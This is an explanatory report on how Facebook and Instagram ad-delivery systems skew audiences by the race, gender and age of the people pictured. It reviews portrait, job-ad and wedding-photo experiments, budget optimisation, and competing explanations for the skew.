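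Before the experiment, press reports had described older men receiving ads that pictured young women. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook’s Global Ad Machine Is The Company’s $80 Billion Annual Lifeblood*, published in December 2020, described ads for Musical.ly, the lip-synching app that became TikTok. The ads showed teenage girls dancing provocatively and seemed meant for young girls, but Facebook employees kept seeing them in their own feeds. One employee found that the advertising system was optimising delivery for the people who interacted with the ads most, middle-aged men. The ads ran for at least a year and a half. According to a Facebook spokesperson, they stopped after the company, in June 2019, banned ads that suggest a sexualised interaction.

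The Musical.ly campaign was a real one that skewed in the same direction, but it had no comparison ad, and the videos' sexual content could explain their audience. The 2022 experiment used cropped portraits in an ad for a career guide. A ban on sexualised ads would not affect these pictures, but the ones of young women still reached a disproportionate number of older men. An employer who chooses such a picture to attract young women might pay to reach older men instead.

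### Pictures of children

Ads picturing children went more often to women in all three campaigns. In the all-ages campaign, women made up 59.4% of the audience for pictures of children, compared with 48% to 52% for the other age groups. Congruent skew can't explain this, because pictures of girls reached an audience that was 55% women, so pictures of boys must have reached one with an even larger share of women. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that women have engaged more with such ads in the past, and they warn that this delivery pattern reinforces a stereotype of women as caretakers.

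A later test on Instagram by The New York Times had the opposite result. Keller and Valentino-DeVries (2024), in *On Instagram, a Jewelry Ad Draws Solicitations for Sex With a 5-Year-Old*, report that a seller of children's jewellery contacted the newspaper because her ads had gone almost entirely to adult men. The newspaper then promoted her photographs to people interested in topics such as childhood and dance, a group that Meta's tools estimated to be 68% women. Photographs of a necklace and a tank top with no child in them reached audiences that averaged 64% men. When a five-year-old girl wore the items, with her face turned away from the camera, men made up 95% of the audience. The men who responded included convicted sex offenders.

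Meta called the test a "manufactured experience". It said the result was due in part to competition for female viewers and the low quality of the ads, which came from new accounts and had no text. Sapiezynski, whom the newspaper consulted, replied that low quality would not explain why the pictures with the child went to more men than the pictures without her.

His answer is persuasive about the direction of the effect, though the test used one child and was less tightly controlled than the Northeastern campaigns. Both results can be right, because the Northeastern team used close portraits of many children in an ad for a career guide, whereas the newspaper showed a child's body in an ad for clothing and jewellery. A child's presence alone evidently does not determine whether an ad goes to women or men, so an advertiser can't rely on a picture of a child to reach mothers.

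### How far the results extend

The three campaigns produced nine regressions with 54 coefficients, not counting the intercepts. Two or three of these would be expected to look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the effect of race on the Black share or the effect of children's faces on the women's share, since both were significant at the 0.1% level in every campaign. Results that appeared in only one campaign are less certain. For example, ads with Black faces reached slightly more users aged 35 and over in the younger stock-photo campaign, but not in the synthetic one.

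The experiment covered only Black and white faces and only Black and white voters in two states. Each picture was a close portrait of one person. Kaplan and colleagues caution that delivery could differ for ads that show a mixed group, a person whose appearance does not fit gender stereotypes, or a busier background. Every ad had the objective "Traffic", so the results describe delivery for an advertiser who wants clicks. A smaller test that balanced the voter lists by neighbourhood poverty still found a significant racial skew.

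Meta did not dispute the findings in its comment to Gizmodo. A spokesperson said that the research highlighted a concern for the whole industry and that the company was building technology to help address it. The study covers only Facebook, because the researchers lacked the targeting and reporting tools they needed on other platforms.

### Later studies

No study published between 2023 and 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment with matched faces on Meta's platforms, TikTok, Google, LinkedIn or Snapchat. The closest study is *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024), which compared Instagram ads that pictured people with lighter and darker skin. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) compared how Meta delivers ads for different schools, and it used pictures of campuses and logos instead of faces because earlier work had shown that faces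 influence delivery.

Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026), in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, analysed more than 110,000 Meta ads from the 2024 European Parliament elections, none of them targeted by gender. Populist parties' ads reached more men than other parties' ads did, widening the gap between men's and women's shares of the audience by 6.2 percentage points. The analysis used the content of the pictures only as a control, so it does not show whether picturing a man or a woman changed who saw an ad.

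Recent studies of other platforms have addressed different questions. *Into the Unknown* found that Google showed a state agency's search ads for small-business support more often to users it had labelled male, but the study did not vary pictures of people. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) examined how users' behaviour and the price of their devices affect which ads TikTok shows them.

An audit reported by The Intercept (2021) gives some reason to expect platforms to differ. It ran the same job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for a Domino's ad than for an Instacart ad, in line with the gender difference between the two workforces. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. The audit compared employers and did not test faces, but its results make it risky to assume that portraits would affect ad delivery on LinkedIn as they did on Facebook.

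*Computer algorithms prefer headless women* (2018) describes an earlier Snapchat experiment with pictured people. The experimenters advertised a French computer science school with several pictures of men and women and let the platform decide how often to show each. Snapchat showed a picture of a complete male torso more to teenagers, and the picture of a woman that it showed most often did not include her head. These results concern which pictures the system favoured, so they do not show whether women on Snapchat see more ads that picture women.

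## Job ads that differ only in the face shown

A plain portrait gives the delivery system little information besides the face. A real job ad also names an occupation, links to vacancies and often shows a workplace, and any of these could affect delivery more than the face does. On 12 May 2022 Kaplan and colleagues ran a fourth campaign to test whether the face still mattered in job ads. On average, a job ad with a Black person's face reached an audience whose Black share was 10.5 percentage points higher than that of the same ad with a white person's face. Changing the face from a man's to a woman's made no significant difference to the share of women in the audience.

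### Eleven occupations, four faces

The researchers advertised the 11 occupations from the 2019 study: AI engineer, doctor, janitor, lawyer, logger, nurse, preschool teacher, restaurant server, secretary, supermarket clerk and taxi driver. For each job, they took a relevant stock picture with nobody in it and overlaid a synthetic face of a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. This fixed the main weakness of the 2019 job ads, in which changing the person meant changing the whole photograph.

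The campaign used 44 pictures. Each ran as two ads, one for each arrangement of the Florida and North Carolina voter lists, for a total of 88. The ads ran for 24 hours, cost $217 and produced 22,090 impressions. Each linked to the matching page of listings on Indeed, a job site, and the researchers declared all of them to Facebook as employment ads. At the time, that declaration limited an advertiser's targeting options but did not make Facebook balance the delivery.

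The researchers again used regression, this time with a separate baseline for each occupation. The face's effect is therefore measured within each job: a nurse ad against another nurse ad, a taxi ad against another taxi ad. The results, in percentage points:

| Change of face | Audience share measured | Average share before the change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| White woman to Black woman | Black | 54.4% | +14.1 |
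| White man to Black man | Black | 57.0% | +7.0 |
| White to Black, all ads | Black | 55.7% | +10.5 |
| Black man to Black woman | Women | 48.0% | +2.3 (not significant) |
| White man to white woman | Women | 48.9% | −2.0 (not significant) |
| Man to woman, all ads | Women | 48.4% | +0.2 (not significant) |

One sentence in the paper swaps the labels for women's and men's faces, but the paper's table and interpretation of the results match the figures above.

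The paper's most striking example is the lumber ad, whose audience was 28% Black when it showed a white man's face and 55% Black when it showed a Black man's. This 27-point gap is far from typical. Every job ran with both faces, so the 7.0-point estimate for men is the average of 11 gaps, which must add up to about 77 points. Without lumber, the other ten jobs average about 5 points. Kaplan and colleagues report that the vast majority of the job ads skewed toward the race of the person pictured, by amounts that varied with the job.

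The effect was twice as large for women's faces as for men's. The paper doesn't explain why or test whether the difference is statistically significant. With only 11 jobs, one unusual job can move an average by a couple of points, as lumber did, so the difference may not hold for other jobs or faces.

The result for gender differs less from the portrait campaigns than it seems. In those campaigns, a woman's face raised the share of women in the audience only in the two that excluded older users. The paper's list of campaigns gives no age cap for the job ads, so they are probably closer to the all-ages campaign, where the effect of gender was also insignificant. The list is not fully reliable on this point, since it also omits the cap that the text describes for the synthetic portraits. Older men's disproportionate share of the ads with young women may again have hidden a modest skew toward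 women. The paper does not break down the job ads' audiences by age, which would help to check this.

### How the occupation and the face combine

As in the 2019 study, ads for different jobs reached very different audiences, regardless of who was pictured. The janitor ads, for instance, went disproportionately to Black women.

Picturing a Black man in the lumber ad raised the Black share of its audience, while the occupation lowered it. With a white man's face, the ad reached an audience that was 28% Black, 29 points below the 57% average for job ads picturing a white man. With a Black man's face, the share rose to almost 57%, still below the 64% average for job ads picturing a Black man.

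Janitor ads already skew toward Black users, and picturing a Black person increases that skew, while picturing a white person reduces it. If a janitor ad with a white face reached an audience that was 70% Black, a face effect of average size would raise that share to about 80% for the same ad with a Black face. The employer could bring the audience closer to an even split by picturing a white janitor, but the ad would still reach far more Black users than a lumber ad with the same face.

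The regression assumes that a face adds the same number of percentage points in every job. This can only be roughly true, because a share cannot pass 100% and a high share has less room to rise. A face that triples the ratio of Black to white viewers would raise a 28% share to 54%, but an 80% share only to 92%.

One would expect the auction to combine face and occupation this way, because a face that raises the platform's forecast for Black users can offset an occupation that lowers it.

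The same reasoning suggests why the face mattered less here than in the portrait campaigns. In the closest comparison, the synthetic portraits of adults, the gap was 31 points, about three times the average in the job ads. The picture in a job ad also shows a workplace, and the headline and link give the system a good deal of information about who has responded to similar ads before. A face probably adds less to a forecast that already has this information.

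That explanation is plausible but untested. The campaigns ran on different days, from different advertising accounts and possibly to users of different ages, so their effect sizes are not strictly comparable. In the researchers' small test with voter lists balanced by neighbourhood poverty, plain portraits produced a gap of only 8.5 points, smaller than the gap for the job ads. Running the same faces with and without a workplace behind them, on the same day, would show how much the background matters.

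### Using a picture to reach people an employer can't target

Kaplan and colleagues draw two opposite lessons from the job ads, one of them hopeful for employers who want more applicants from an under-represented group. Platforms do not allow US advertisers to target job ads by demographic group, as *Into the Unknown* noted in 2026, but employers can still choose the picture. A lumber company that pictures a Black man may reach many more Black users without demographic targeting. The restriction on targeting also has gaps, since the Northeastern team's own job ads used uploaded lists of voters selected by race.

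The picture can also influence what people do once they see the ad. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which recruitment ads picturing more diverse people attracted more interest from minority candidates without putting off majority candidates. In *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook*, Nagaraj Rao and Korolova (2023) review similar research and attribute the results to job seekers judging from the people pictured whether they would fit in.

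The two effects multiply. Suppose each version of the lumber ad reaches 10,000 people and 1% of viewers apply, except that 1.5% of Black viewers apply when the man pictured is Black. The company would get 28 Black and 72 white applicants with the white man's face, and about 83 Black and 45 white applicants with the Black man's face.

With a fixed number of impressions on Facebook, changing a white face to a Black one also means that some white users never get the ad. The earlier recruitment studies would not have picked this up, because they measured how people reacted to an ad in front of them, and white candidates were not discouraged. Going by the averages in the table, the change moves about 105 of every 1,000 impressions from white users to Black users, which leaves white users with nearly a quarter fewer. Gizmodo similarly pointed out that companies that choose their pictures to show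 that they value diversity do not want fewer white people to see the ad as a result. An employer who wants to widen the pool of applicants, rather than shift it, would do better to run versions with different faces and pay for both.

Picturing women in the job ads did not measurably lead the algorithm to show the ads to more women. The results therefore do not support the suggestion, in Northeastern University's article on the study, that employers who want more women can picture women and the algorithm will pick up on it. Picturing a woman logger might still encourage women who see the ad to apply.

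### When the default picture is a white man

Kaplan and colleagues also argue that when employers habitually picture white men in their ads without giving the choice much thought, the harm is greater than earlier research suggested. That research found that minority candidates respond less to such ads. The job ad results show that Black users are also less likely to receive them. In the lumber example, the white man's face cut the Black share of the audience by about half.

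Neither employers nor the people who miss out on a job ad can easily notice the skew. An employer would have to repeat something like the researchers' experiment to find it, and the people who miss out have even less information. Someone can buy a newspaper aimed at other readers to check whether its job ads are better, but a Facebook user has no simple way to look through the ads shown to other people. Ali and colleagues raised this problem in 2019 and added that users cannot correct the platform's negative predictions about them, such as that they would not want to work at a lumber yard.

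Some defend the skew as efficient, since an employer may get more clicks for the money from a matched audience if white users click less on job ads that picture Black people, and Black users less on those that picture white people. Sapiezynski told Gizmodo that this would not be a reasonable justification even if it were true. Newspapers once printed separate job listings by race and gender, which could also be called efficient as long as employers were prejudiced, but society rejected the practice. He also doubted that the system serves advertisers that well, because it relies on crude associations between pictures and past behaviour without accounting for an ad's purpose. The study can't settle how well the system serves advertisers, because it measured who saw the ads but did not track who applied.

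Nagaraj Rao and Korolova go further and treat picture choice as a possible way around the targeting rules. They call picturing only one group "almost analogous to explicitly targeting that demographic". That overstates the picture's effect on the delivery of these job ads. Even the lumber ad with a white man's face had an audience that was more than a quarter Black, whereas an employer who could exclude Black users outright would reach none. Their examples mainly concern gender, and the job ads showed no effect of the pictured person's gender on delivery. The comparison is stronger if it includes the picture's influence on who applies, which doesn't depend on the delivery system.

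Kaplan and colleagues decline to say how anti-discrimination law would treat the effect, because it can work for or against socially desirable outcomes. For example, the 27-point skew in the lumber ads could help one employer recruit Black loggers but cause another to overlook them.

### Delivery since May 2022

The job ads ran before Meta began to correct the delivery of employment ads, so the 10.5-point gap describes the uncorrected system. According to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), the company had extended its Variance Reduction System, which brings an ad's audience closer to the mix of eligible users, to US employment and credit ads by 26 October 2023, 17 months after the campaign.

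Later tests of job ads have varied the job instead of the face. The campaign group Global Witness paid to run real Indeed vacancies on Facebook and found that their delivery differed by gender. A lawyer interviewed in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* said the ads used gender-neutral pictures and wording, so the skew cannot have come from the gender of anyone pictured.

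Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, provide the best available evidence of how a repeat of the study by Kaplan and colleagues might turn out. They ran an ad for a hair product that they expected to go mainly to Black users, specifically women, and changed only the category they declared to Meta. Without any correction for skew, 60–65% of the ad's impressions went to Black users. When they declared it as a housing ad, that share fell to 43–44%, close to their estimate of the Black share of eligible users. When they declared it as an employment or credit ad, the share was still 55–60%. The test used one product ad, shown to three separate audiences, with no second version showing a different face. But if the correction works as weakly on real job ads, much of the racial skew that Kaplan and colleagues measured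 could remain.

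## Wedding photographs with lighter and darker skin

The Northeastern experiments measured who received each ad, but not how people responded to the person in it. In *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, Neil Sehgal of the University of Pennsylvania and Dan Svirsky of Harvard Business School measured responses by running Instagram ads for wedding photographers and counting likes. Pictures of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned models did equally well overall when shown whole, but those of lighter-skinned models did better when the researchers cropped the pictures so that skin filled more of the frame.

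The wedding experiment also showed a skew in how much was spent on each picture. The Northeastern team gave every picture its own budget, so each one reached an audience and only the make-up of that audience varied. Many advertisers instead let several pictures share a budget, and Meta's software decides how much to spend on each. When the wedding pictures shared a budget, the software spent about 64% of it on those with lighter-skinned models.

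### Six sets of four pictures

Changing only the skin colour in a photograph is hard. Photographs of two couples differ in pose and lighting, and editing the skin in one photograph also alters its shadows and contrast. Sehgal and Svirsky therefore compared each pair of pictures twice, first whole and then cropped to remove details such as flowers or the dress. If viewers respond to skin colour, the gap in likes should change when skin takes up more of the picture.

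The researchers made six sets of four pictures. Each set had a picture with lighter skin and one with darker skin, plus a cropped version of each. In two sets, the lighter and darker pictures showed different models in the same pose. For two others, the researchers used Photoshop to darken the skin in a photograph, and for the last two they lightened it.

All 24 ads ran in the Instagram feed with the objective "Engagement", under which Meta looks for people who will like, comment on or share an ad. The target audience was US adults with an interest in wedding photography, about 9.6 million people. Each ad had a budget of $18.39 for 24 hours. Together the ads reached 34,419 people and got 7,530 likes.

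### The difference in differences

The table gives the share of viewers who liked each kind of picture:

| | Whole | Cropped | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 18.4% (1,926 of 10,449) | 30.8% (1,954 of 6,335) | +12.4 points |
| Darker skin | 18.3% (1,915 of 10,446) | 24.1% (1,735 of 7,189) | +5.8 points |

The main measure is a *difference in differences*, the change for lighter skin minus the change for darker skin:

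(30.8 − 18.4) − (24.1 − 18.3) = 12.4 − 5.8 = 6.6 percentage points

A positive number means cropping helped the lighter pictures more. The subtraction removes any appeal that one picture in a pair had from the start, and any effect of cropping that both share. The paper's regression gives 6.4 points because it leaves out 260 viewers whose gender Meta did not report.

The difference was positive in all six sets, ranging from about 4 to 12 points. Odd-looking edits can't explain its direction. If edited skin put viewers off, the difference should have reversed in the two sets where the researchers edited the lighter picture. It was smaller in those sets (7 and 4 points, compared with 11 and 7 where they edited the darker one), but darker skin was still at a disadvantage.

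Cropping also changes the brightness of the pictures, though. A close-up of light skin is brighter than a close-up of dark skin, so a preference for bright pictures could produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment also can't separate a response to skin tone from a response to the race that viewers infer from it.

Sehgal and Svirsky pre-registered this comparison by publicly recording the measure before running the experiment. They did not pre-register the test of the budget tool, the Brazilian replication or the 50-state run described below, so those results are exploratory.

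### Who saw each version

Meta showed the four kinds of picture to very different audiences:

| | Women | Aged 18–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter, whole | 84.4% | 61.9% |
| Darker, whole | 80.3% | 54.6% |
| Lighter, cropped | 39.2% | 33.1% |
| Darker, cropped | 52.5% | 41.1% |

Cropping had a larger effect than complexion. It lowered the women's share by 45 points for lighter skin and 28 points for darker skin, whereas the two cropped versions differed by 13 points. The whole pictures are recognisably about a wedding, but a crop may show little more than a bare back, since three of the sets feature dresses with keyhole, racerback or V-shaped backs. Northeastern University reported a similar pattern for the 2022 portraits, where pictures of young women went more to older men.

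Sehgal and Svirsky did not use voter lists to work out the race of viewers, so their results don't show whether the lighter pictures went disproportionately to white users and the darker ones to Black users.

The missing information also makes the likes harder to interpret. Suppose 70% of the people who could see the ads are white and 30% are Black, and everyone likes 30% of pictures of models of their own race and 20% of the others. If both pictures go to that mix of people, the lighter one gets likes from 27% of viewers and the darker one from 23%, although neither group has a general preference for lighter skin. If Meta sends each picture only to people of the model's race, both get likes from 30% of viewers.

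### Viewers' tastes or Meta's choice of viewers

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain why experiments like this one can't cleanly separate the effects of an ad's content and its audience. The platform randomly assigns users to be eligible for one ad or the other, but then chooses different kinds of people from each group to see the ads. They call this *divergent delivery* and show that it can even reverse which ad appears to perform better.

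Lighter-skin pictures could get a higher like rate even if both frequent likers and other users slightly prefer the darker-skin ones. In an invented example, frequent likers like 40% of the lighter pictures and 42% of the darker ones, while other users like 10% and 12%. If frequent likers make up 60% of the audience for the lighter pictures and 40% for the darker ones, the advertiser sees like rates of 28% for the lighter pictures and 24% for the darker ones.

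In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) tested for differences between audiences across 181,890 comparisons of ads. Several of the team work for Meta, which gave them access to data that outsiders lack. Of the differences they tested, 25% were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 5%. They regard this divergence as intentional, because it tells advertisers how each ad would perform in normal use. For a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of a picture, they recommend the objective "Reach" and identical budgets, bids, schedules, audiences and placements. In 20 past tests with closely matched settings and a similar objective, they found no evidence of imbalance.

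The wedding ads had matching budgets and placements, but their campaign objective was "Engagement" instead of "Reach". Burtch and colleagues advise outside researchers to be wary when a test for a difference in viewers' age or gender gives a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) above 1.5. The difference in viewers' gender between the two kinds of cropped picture has a t-statistic of about 16.

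Sehgal and Svirsky tried to separate the two influences in two ways. First, they adjusted for viewers' gender and age, which reduced the penalty from 6.4 to 5.6 points. Gender and age therefore explain little of it, but they could not adjust for race, income or any other trait that Meta did not report.

The second check was unplanned. To compare racial attitudes between states, the researchers ran all 24 ads separately in each of the 50 states, 1,200 ads in total. Meta warned them that it could not optimise the audiences properly with so many ads running at once, and recommended no more than 250 for an account of their size. The overall like rate fell to 12%, from 22% in the main experiment.

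Cropping raised the like rate for lighter pictures from 12.6% to 14.1% and left the rate for darker ones almost unchanged at about 11.4%. Sehgal and Svirsky conclude that the effect persisted without Meta's optimisation, but at 1.6 points it was only a quarter of its original size. The overall like rate also fell, but not by enough to explain all of this drop. The drop would be expected if Meta's choice of viewers had caused much of the original gap. Other differences between the runs might also be responsible. For example, the second run reached about as many people in Wyoming as in California.

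It isn't clear that optimisation was off, either. Klein's *Introducing Graph API v5.0 and Marketing API v5.0* (2019), on Facebook's developer blog, explained that when an advertiser runs too many ads, fewer of them complete the "learning phase", in which the system works out how best to deliver an ad. A Facebook executive quoted in AdExchanger's *Facebook To Start Capping Ad Volume In The Name Of Performance* (2020) gave the same reason for limiting smaller advertisers to 250 ads, saying that when there are too many, the system shows each ad too rarely to learn much about it.

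Under these explanations, the system had too little data on each ad but did not ignore the pictures. The 2019 tests with transparent pictures suggest that Facebook can use a picture to choose an audience before anyone reacts to the ad, so a lack of reactions would not necessarily prevent this. In the 50-state run, the darker cropped pictures reached 11,488 people and the lighter ones 7,783. That gap would be surprising if the system had treated all the pictures alike, unless many ads failed to spend their budgets.

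The comparison between states is too noisy to be useful. The measured penalty ranged from −10 points in Wisconsin to +21 in Pennsylvania, but each state had only about 870 viewers, spread over four kinds of picture, so sampling error alone is about 4 points. The state figures were not highly correlated with seven existing measures of racial attitudes, such as surveys and the number of hate groups. The researchers noted that these measures mostly don't match one another either. Noise in the state figures would also weaken any correlation.

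### The same pictures in Brazil

Sehgal and Svirsky repeated the main experiment in Brazil with the same pictures and budgets but Portuguese captions. The ads reached 131,219 people, nearly four times as many as in the United States. Cropping raised the like rate from 14.1% to 18.1% for lighter skin and from 12.2% to 15.0% for darker skin, so the increase was about 1.3 points larger for lighter skin.

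The Brazilian result supports the American one only weakly. The penalty was about a fifth as large as in the United States and appeared in four of the six sets instead of all six. In the set with a couple holding hands, it reversed by 13 points because the lighter picture did exceptionally well when shown whole. The lighter pictures also had a higher like rate overall when shown whole, which made the baseline less even than in the United States.

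In Brazil, as in the United States, cropping the pictures shifted delivery towards men. Complexion made little difference to the gender of the Brazilian audience, with women making up 64% of viewers for the lighter cropped pictures and 65% for the darker ones. In the United States, the gender gap between the two complexions was 13 percentage points.

### What the darker pictures cost

According to the paper's abstract, an advertiser would have to spend $1,159 on pictures of darker-skinned models to get the engagement that $1,000 buys with lighter-skinned ones. This is an arithmetic mistake. Counting whole and cropped pictures together, 3,880 of 16,784 viewers liked the lighter pictures and 3,650 of 17,635 liked the darker ones. The cost of matching $1,000 spent on lighter pictures is therefore:

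$1,000 × (3,880 / 16,784) ÷ (3,650 / 17,635) ≈ $1,117

The paper also states the increase as 11.59%, which would be about $1,116. The figure of $1,159 probably came from misplacing the decimal point.

Even $1,117 depends on the assumption, stated in an earlier draft of *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, that a dollar reaches the same number of people whichever picture the advertiser uses. In the experiment, the darker pictures had the same budgets but reached 5% more people, which partly offset their lower like rate. Assuming every ad spent its full budget, an advertiser would need to spend only about $1,063 on darker pictures to match the likes from $1,000 of lighter ones. In Brazil, the darker pictures got slightly more likes in total (9,588 against 9,375), so if those ads also spent their full budgets, the darker pictures cost slightly less per like.

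The penalty in the United States also came almost entirely from the close crops. A photographer who advertised there with whole pictures would have paid about the same per like for lighter and darker skin. Likes don't measure bookings, and Sehgal and Svirsky point out that a picture with fewer likes might still persuade more couples to contact the photographer.

### How a shared budget chose between the pictures

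The researchers also ran the six sets with and without Meta's budget optimisation tool. Without it, each picture in a set got a quarter of the money; with it, Meta decided how to divide about $41.50 among the four. Facebook's *Advantage Campaign Budget*, a guide for developers, describes the current version as one that continuously searches for the best opportunities for results and moves money to them.

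With the tool off, Meta spent $124.52 on the pictures with lighter skin and $124.40 on those with darker skin. With it on, Meta spent $159.43 and $89.70, so the pictures with lighter skin got 64% of the money. They reached 9,810 people, more than twice the 4,446 who saw the pictures with darker skin. This skew is in how often Meta shows each kind of picture, so it could arise even if both kinds went to the same mix of users.

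The results for each set suggest how the tool divided the money:

| Set | Likes for lighter pictures, tool off | Likes for darker pictures, tool off | Lighter pictures' share of spending, tool on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso | 167 | 156 | 82% |
| Holding flowers | 216 | 193 | 83% |
| Holding hands | 158 | 151 | 49% |
| Keyhole dress | 199 | 197 | 66% |
| Racerback dress | 373 | 359 | 78% |
| V-back dress | 160 | 171 | 26% |

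With equal budgets, the lighter pictures got 1,273 likes and the darker ones 1,227, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With a shared budget, small leads in likes went with large differences in spending. In five of the six sets, the picture with the most likes under equal budgets also got the most money under the shared budget. The exception was the torso set, where the top two pictures had been only three likes apart.

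The tool therefore seems to favour whichever picture gets the most likes for the money. That would also explain why it spent two-thirds of the money on whole pictures even though viewers liked cropped ones at a higher rate, which had puzzled the researchers. Whole pictures were cheaper to show, so with equal budgets they reached more people and got 1,305 likes, compared with 1,195 for the cropped ones.

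The evidence that the tool generally favours lighter skin is weaker than the 64% figure suggests. The paper supports it with a chi-squared test on the dollars spent. That test is meant for counts of independent events, and it would have given a different answer if the researchers had entered cents. A safer approach is to treat the test as six contests, of which the lighter pictures won four, tied one and lost one. Six contests are too few to rule out chance. The evidence that the tool magnifies small differences is stronger, and if viewers do like lighter-skinned models slightly more often, such a tool could turn that preference into a much larger gap in how often those models appear.

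Advertisers can switch the tool off or set a minimum spend for part of a campaign, though Facebook treats this minimum as a target and does not guarantee it. But for almost the same total spending, the ads got 3,308 likes with the tool on and 2,500 with it off, so a photographer who turned it off to give both models equal exposure would have lost about a quarter of the likes.

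## Why pictures and viewers match: the competing explanations

The leading explanation for congruent skew is that delivery systems use past behaviour to predict which users will respond to which pictures. Researchers have also considered the price of reaching each group, differences in income, and how a system learns from the first clicks on a new ad. For skewed delivery in general, *Into the Unknown* names three core causes: predicted relevance, competition between advertisers, and differences in how much groups engage with ads.

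Any explanation of congruent skew also has to account for cases where pictures and viewers don't match. In the 2022 portrait campaigns, ads showing children went more to women, and ads showing young women went disproportionately to older men. Choosing viewers who resemble the person pictured would not produce this pattern, but predicting clicks might. Kaplan and colleagues note that scammers already exploit such predictions by letting the delivery system find the people most likely to fall for a scam.

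### How Black and white viewers respond to models of each race

*White Americans' preference for Black people in advertising has increased* (Lenk, Hartmann and Sattler, 2024) pooled 62 studies from 1956 to 2022, in which 10,186 Black and white people reacted to ads with Black or white models. Some studies measured whether people liked the ad or would buy the product, and others measured how far they identified with the model.

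The researchers converted each result to Cohen's d, which is the gap between the average ratings of two ads divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. A positive d here means that viewers preferred the Black model. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a d of 0.5 is a gap of three-quarters of a point. Their regression gives these estimates for the first and last years:

| | 1956 | 2022 |
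|---|---|---|
| Black viewers | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| White viewers | −0.34 | 0.14 |

The decline among Black viewers could be due to chance. White viewers' preferences shifted significantly towards Black models, changing from favouring White models to favouring Black models in about 2002 or 2003. Lenk and colleagues describe White viewers as now roughly indifferent, perhaps with a slight preference for Black models. The simplest version of the response explanation, in which each group prefers its own members, therefore fits the 1950s better than the 2020s.

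*Diversity in Advertising in Times of Racial Unrest* (Hartmann, Netzer and Zalta, 2023) also found an advantage for Black models in real display ads. The researchers analysed 77,474 ads that ran in the United States between January 2019 and July 2021 and produced 259.4 billion impressions. The data came from the advertising company Taboola, according to Columbia Business School. The researchers used software to label the race of the people pictured. Ads with a Black model had an average click rate of 0.159%, compared with 0.116% for ads without one. After adjusting for the advertiser, the month and other features of the ad, the researchers found that a Black model raised the odds of a click by about 8%.

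The researchers could not see who clicked. They acknowledge that Taboola's system may have located Black audiences more easily for ads with Black models, in which case showing ads to viewers of the same race as the models could partly explain the higher click rate.

The evidence about white viewers comes from two small experiments that the same team ran between September 2020 and February 2021, after the murder of George Floyd. In the first, 150 Black, 150 white and 150 Asian participants rated how likely they were to click on ads for perfume and wine. The ads with Black models scored higher overall, mainly because white participants rated them higher. A second experiment with 150 white participants and ads for face masks gave the same result.

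If white people like ads with Black models at least as much as ads with white models, it seems odd that a system built to get clicks would send ads with white models to white users.

### How a shared preference can still split the audience

The conflict is only apparent, because a delivery system does not need each group to prefer its own members. Suppose an advertiser runs two ads that differ only in the model, and the platform correctly predicts these click rates:

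| | Black viewers | White viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Ad with a Black model | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Ad with a white model | 2.0% | 2.2% |

Black and white viewers both prefer the ad with the Black model. But the platform chooses who sees each ad by comparing how likely different viewers are to click on it. Black viewers are more likely than white viewers to click on the ad with the Black model, while white viewers are more likely to click on the one with the white model. Each ad's spending therefore shifts towards the group that matches its model.

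Suppose the advertiser bids $1.00 per click and the two ads are of equal quality, so the ad with the Black model is worth 3.0 cents for a Black user and 2.4 cents for a white one. There are 1,000 users of each race, and the best rival ad for each user is worth between 1.5 and 3.5 cents, with every value equally likely. The ad with the Black model wins 750 Black users and 450 white users, so its audience is 62.5% Black. The ad with the white model wins 250 Black users and 350 white users, so its audience is about 42% Black. The Black share of the two audiences differs by 21 percentage points, even though nobody prefers the white model.

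As a rough rule, the audiences split towards the matching group when:

Black rate on Black model ÷ white rate on Black model > Black rate on white model ÷ white rate on white model

In the example, the two sides are 1.25 and 0.91. The inequality holds whenever Black viewers prefer the Black model proportionally more strongly than white viewers do. The 2022 estimates from Lenk and colleagues fit this pattern, at 0.49 for Black viewers and 0.14 for white viewers. These estimates can't be converted directly into click rates, because most people who like an ad don't click on it, but they make the response explanation plausible.

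The small experiments by Hartmann and colleagues are harder to reconcile with it. Their white participants preferred the Black models more strongly than their Black participants did. If the same were true of clicks, the rates in the table would be reversed and delivery of the ad with the Black model would shift towards white users. The meta-analysis deserves more weight because it covers many more people and products. The experiments also took place within months of the Floyd protests and recorded what people said they would click on, which may differ from what they do when scrolling alone.

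Averages by race may also understate what a platform can learn. Lenk and colleagues found that white viewers with less prejudice against Black people, and those who identified less with their own ethnic group, had a stronger preference for Black models. A system that predicts each user's response could show an ad with a Black model to those white users and not to others.

The response explanation also implies that racial skew should shrink if the gap between the two groups' preferences keeps narrowing and delivery systems learn from recent behaviour. That gap fell from about 1.2 in 1956 to 0.35 in 2022.

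### Learning about race without asking

This explanation requires the system to distinguish groups of users, although Facebook does not ask them for their race. In *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*, Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024) studied how Facebook once distinguished such groups for ad targeting. In 2017, advertisers could select users by "ethnic affinity", a category that Facebook inferred from what people liked, posted and engaged with. The researchers bought ads aimed at several of these categories and counted the viewers in 192 media markets. The ads reached more people where the census recorded more members of the matching group, so behaviour on Facebook predicted race well.

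Ads aimed at the African American category reached more people, relative to the local Black population, in states where slavery was legal in 1861. The researchers' explanation is that Black users and other users in those states differ more in the cultural content they engage with, which made it easier for the software to infer who was Black.

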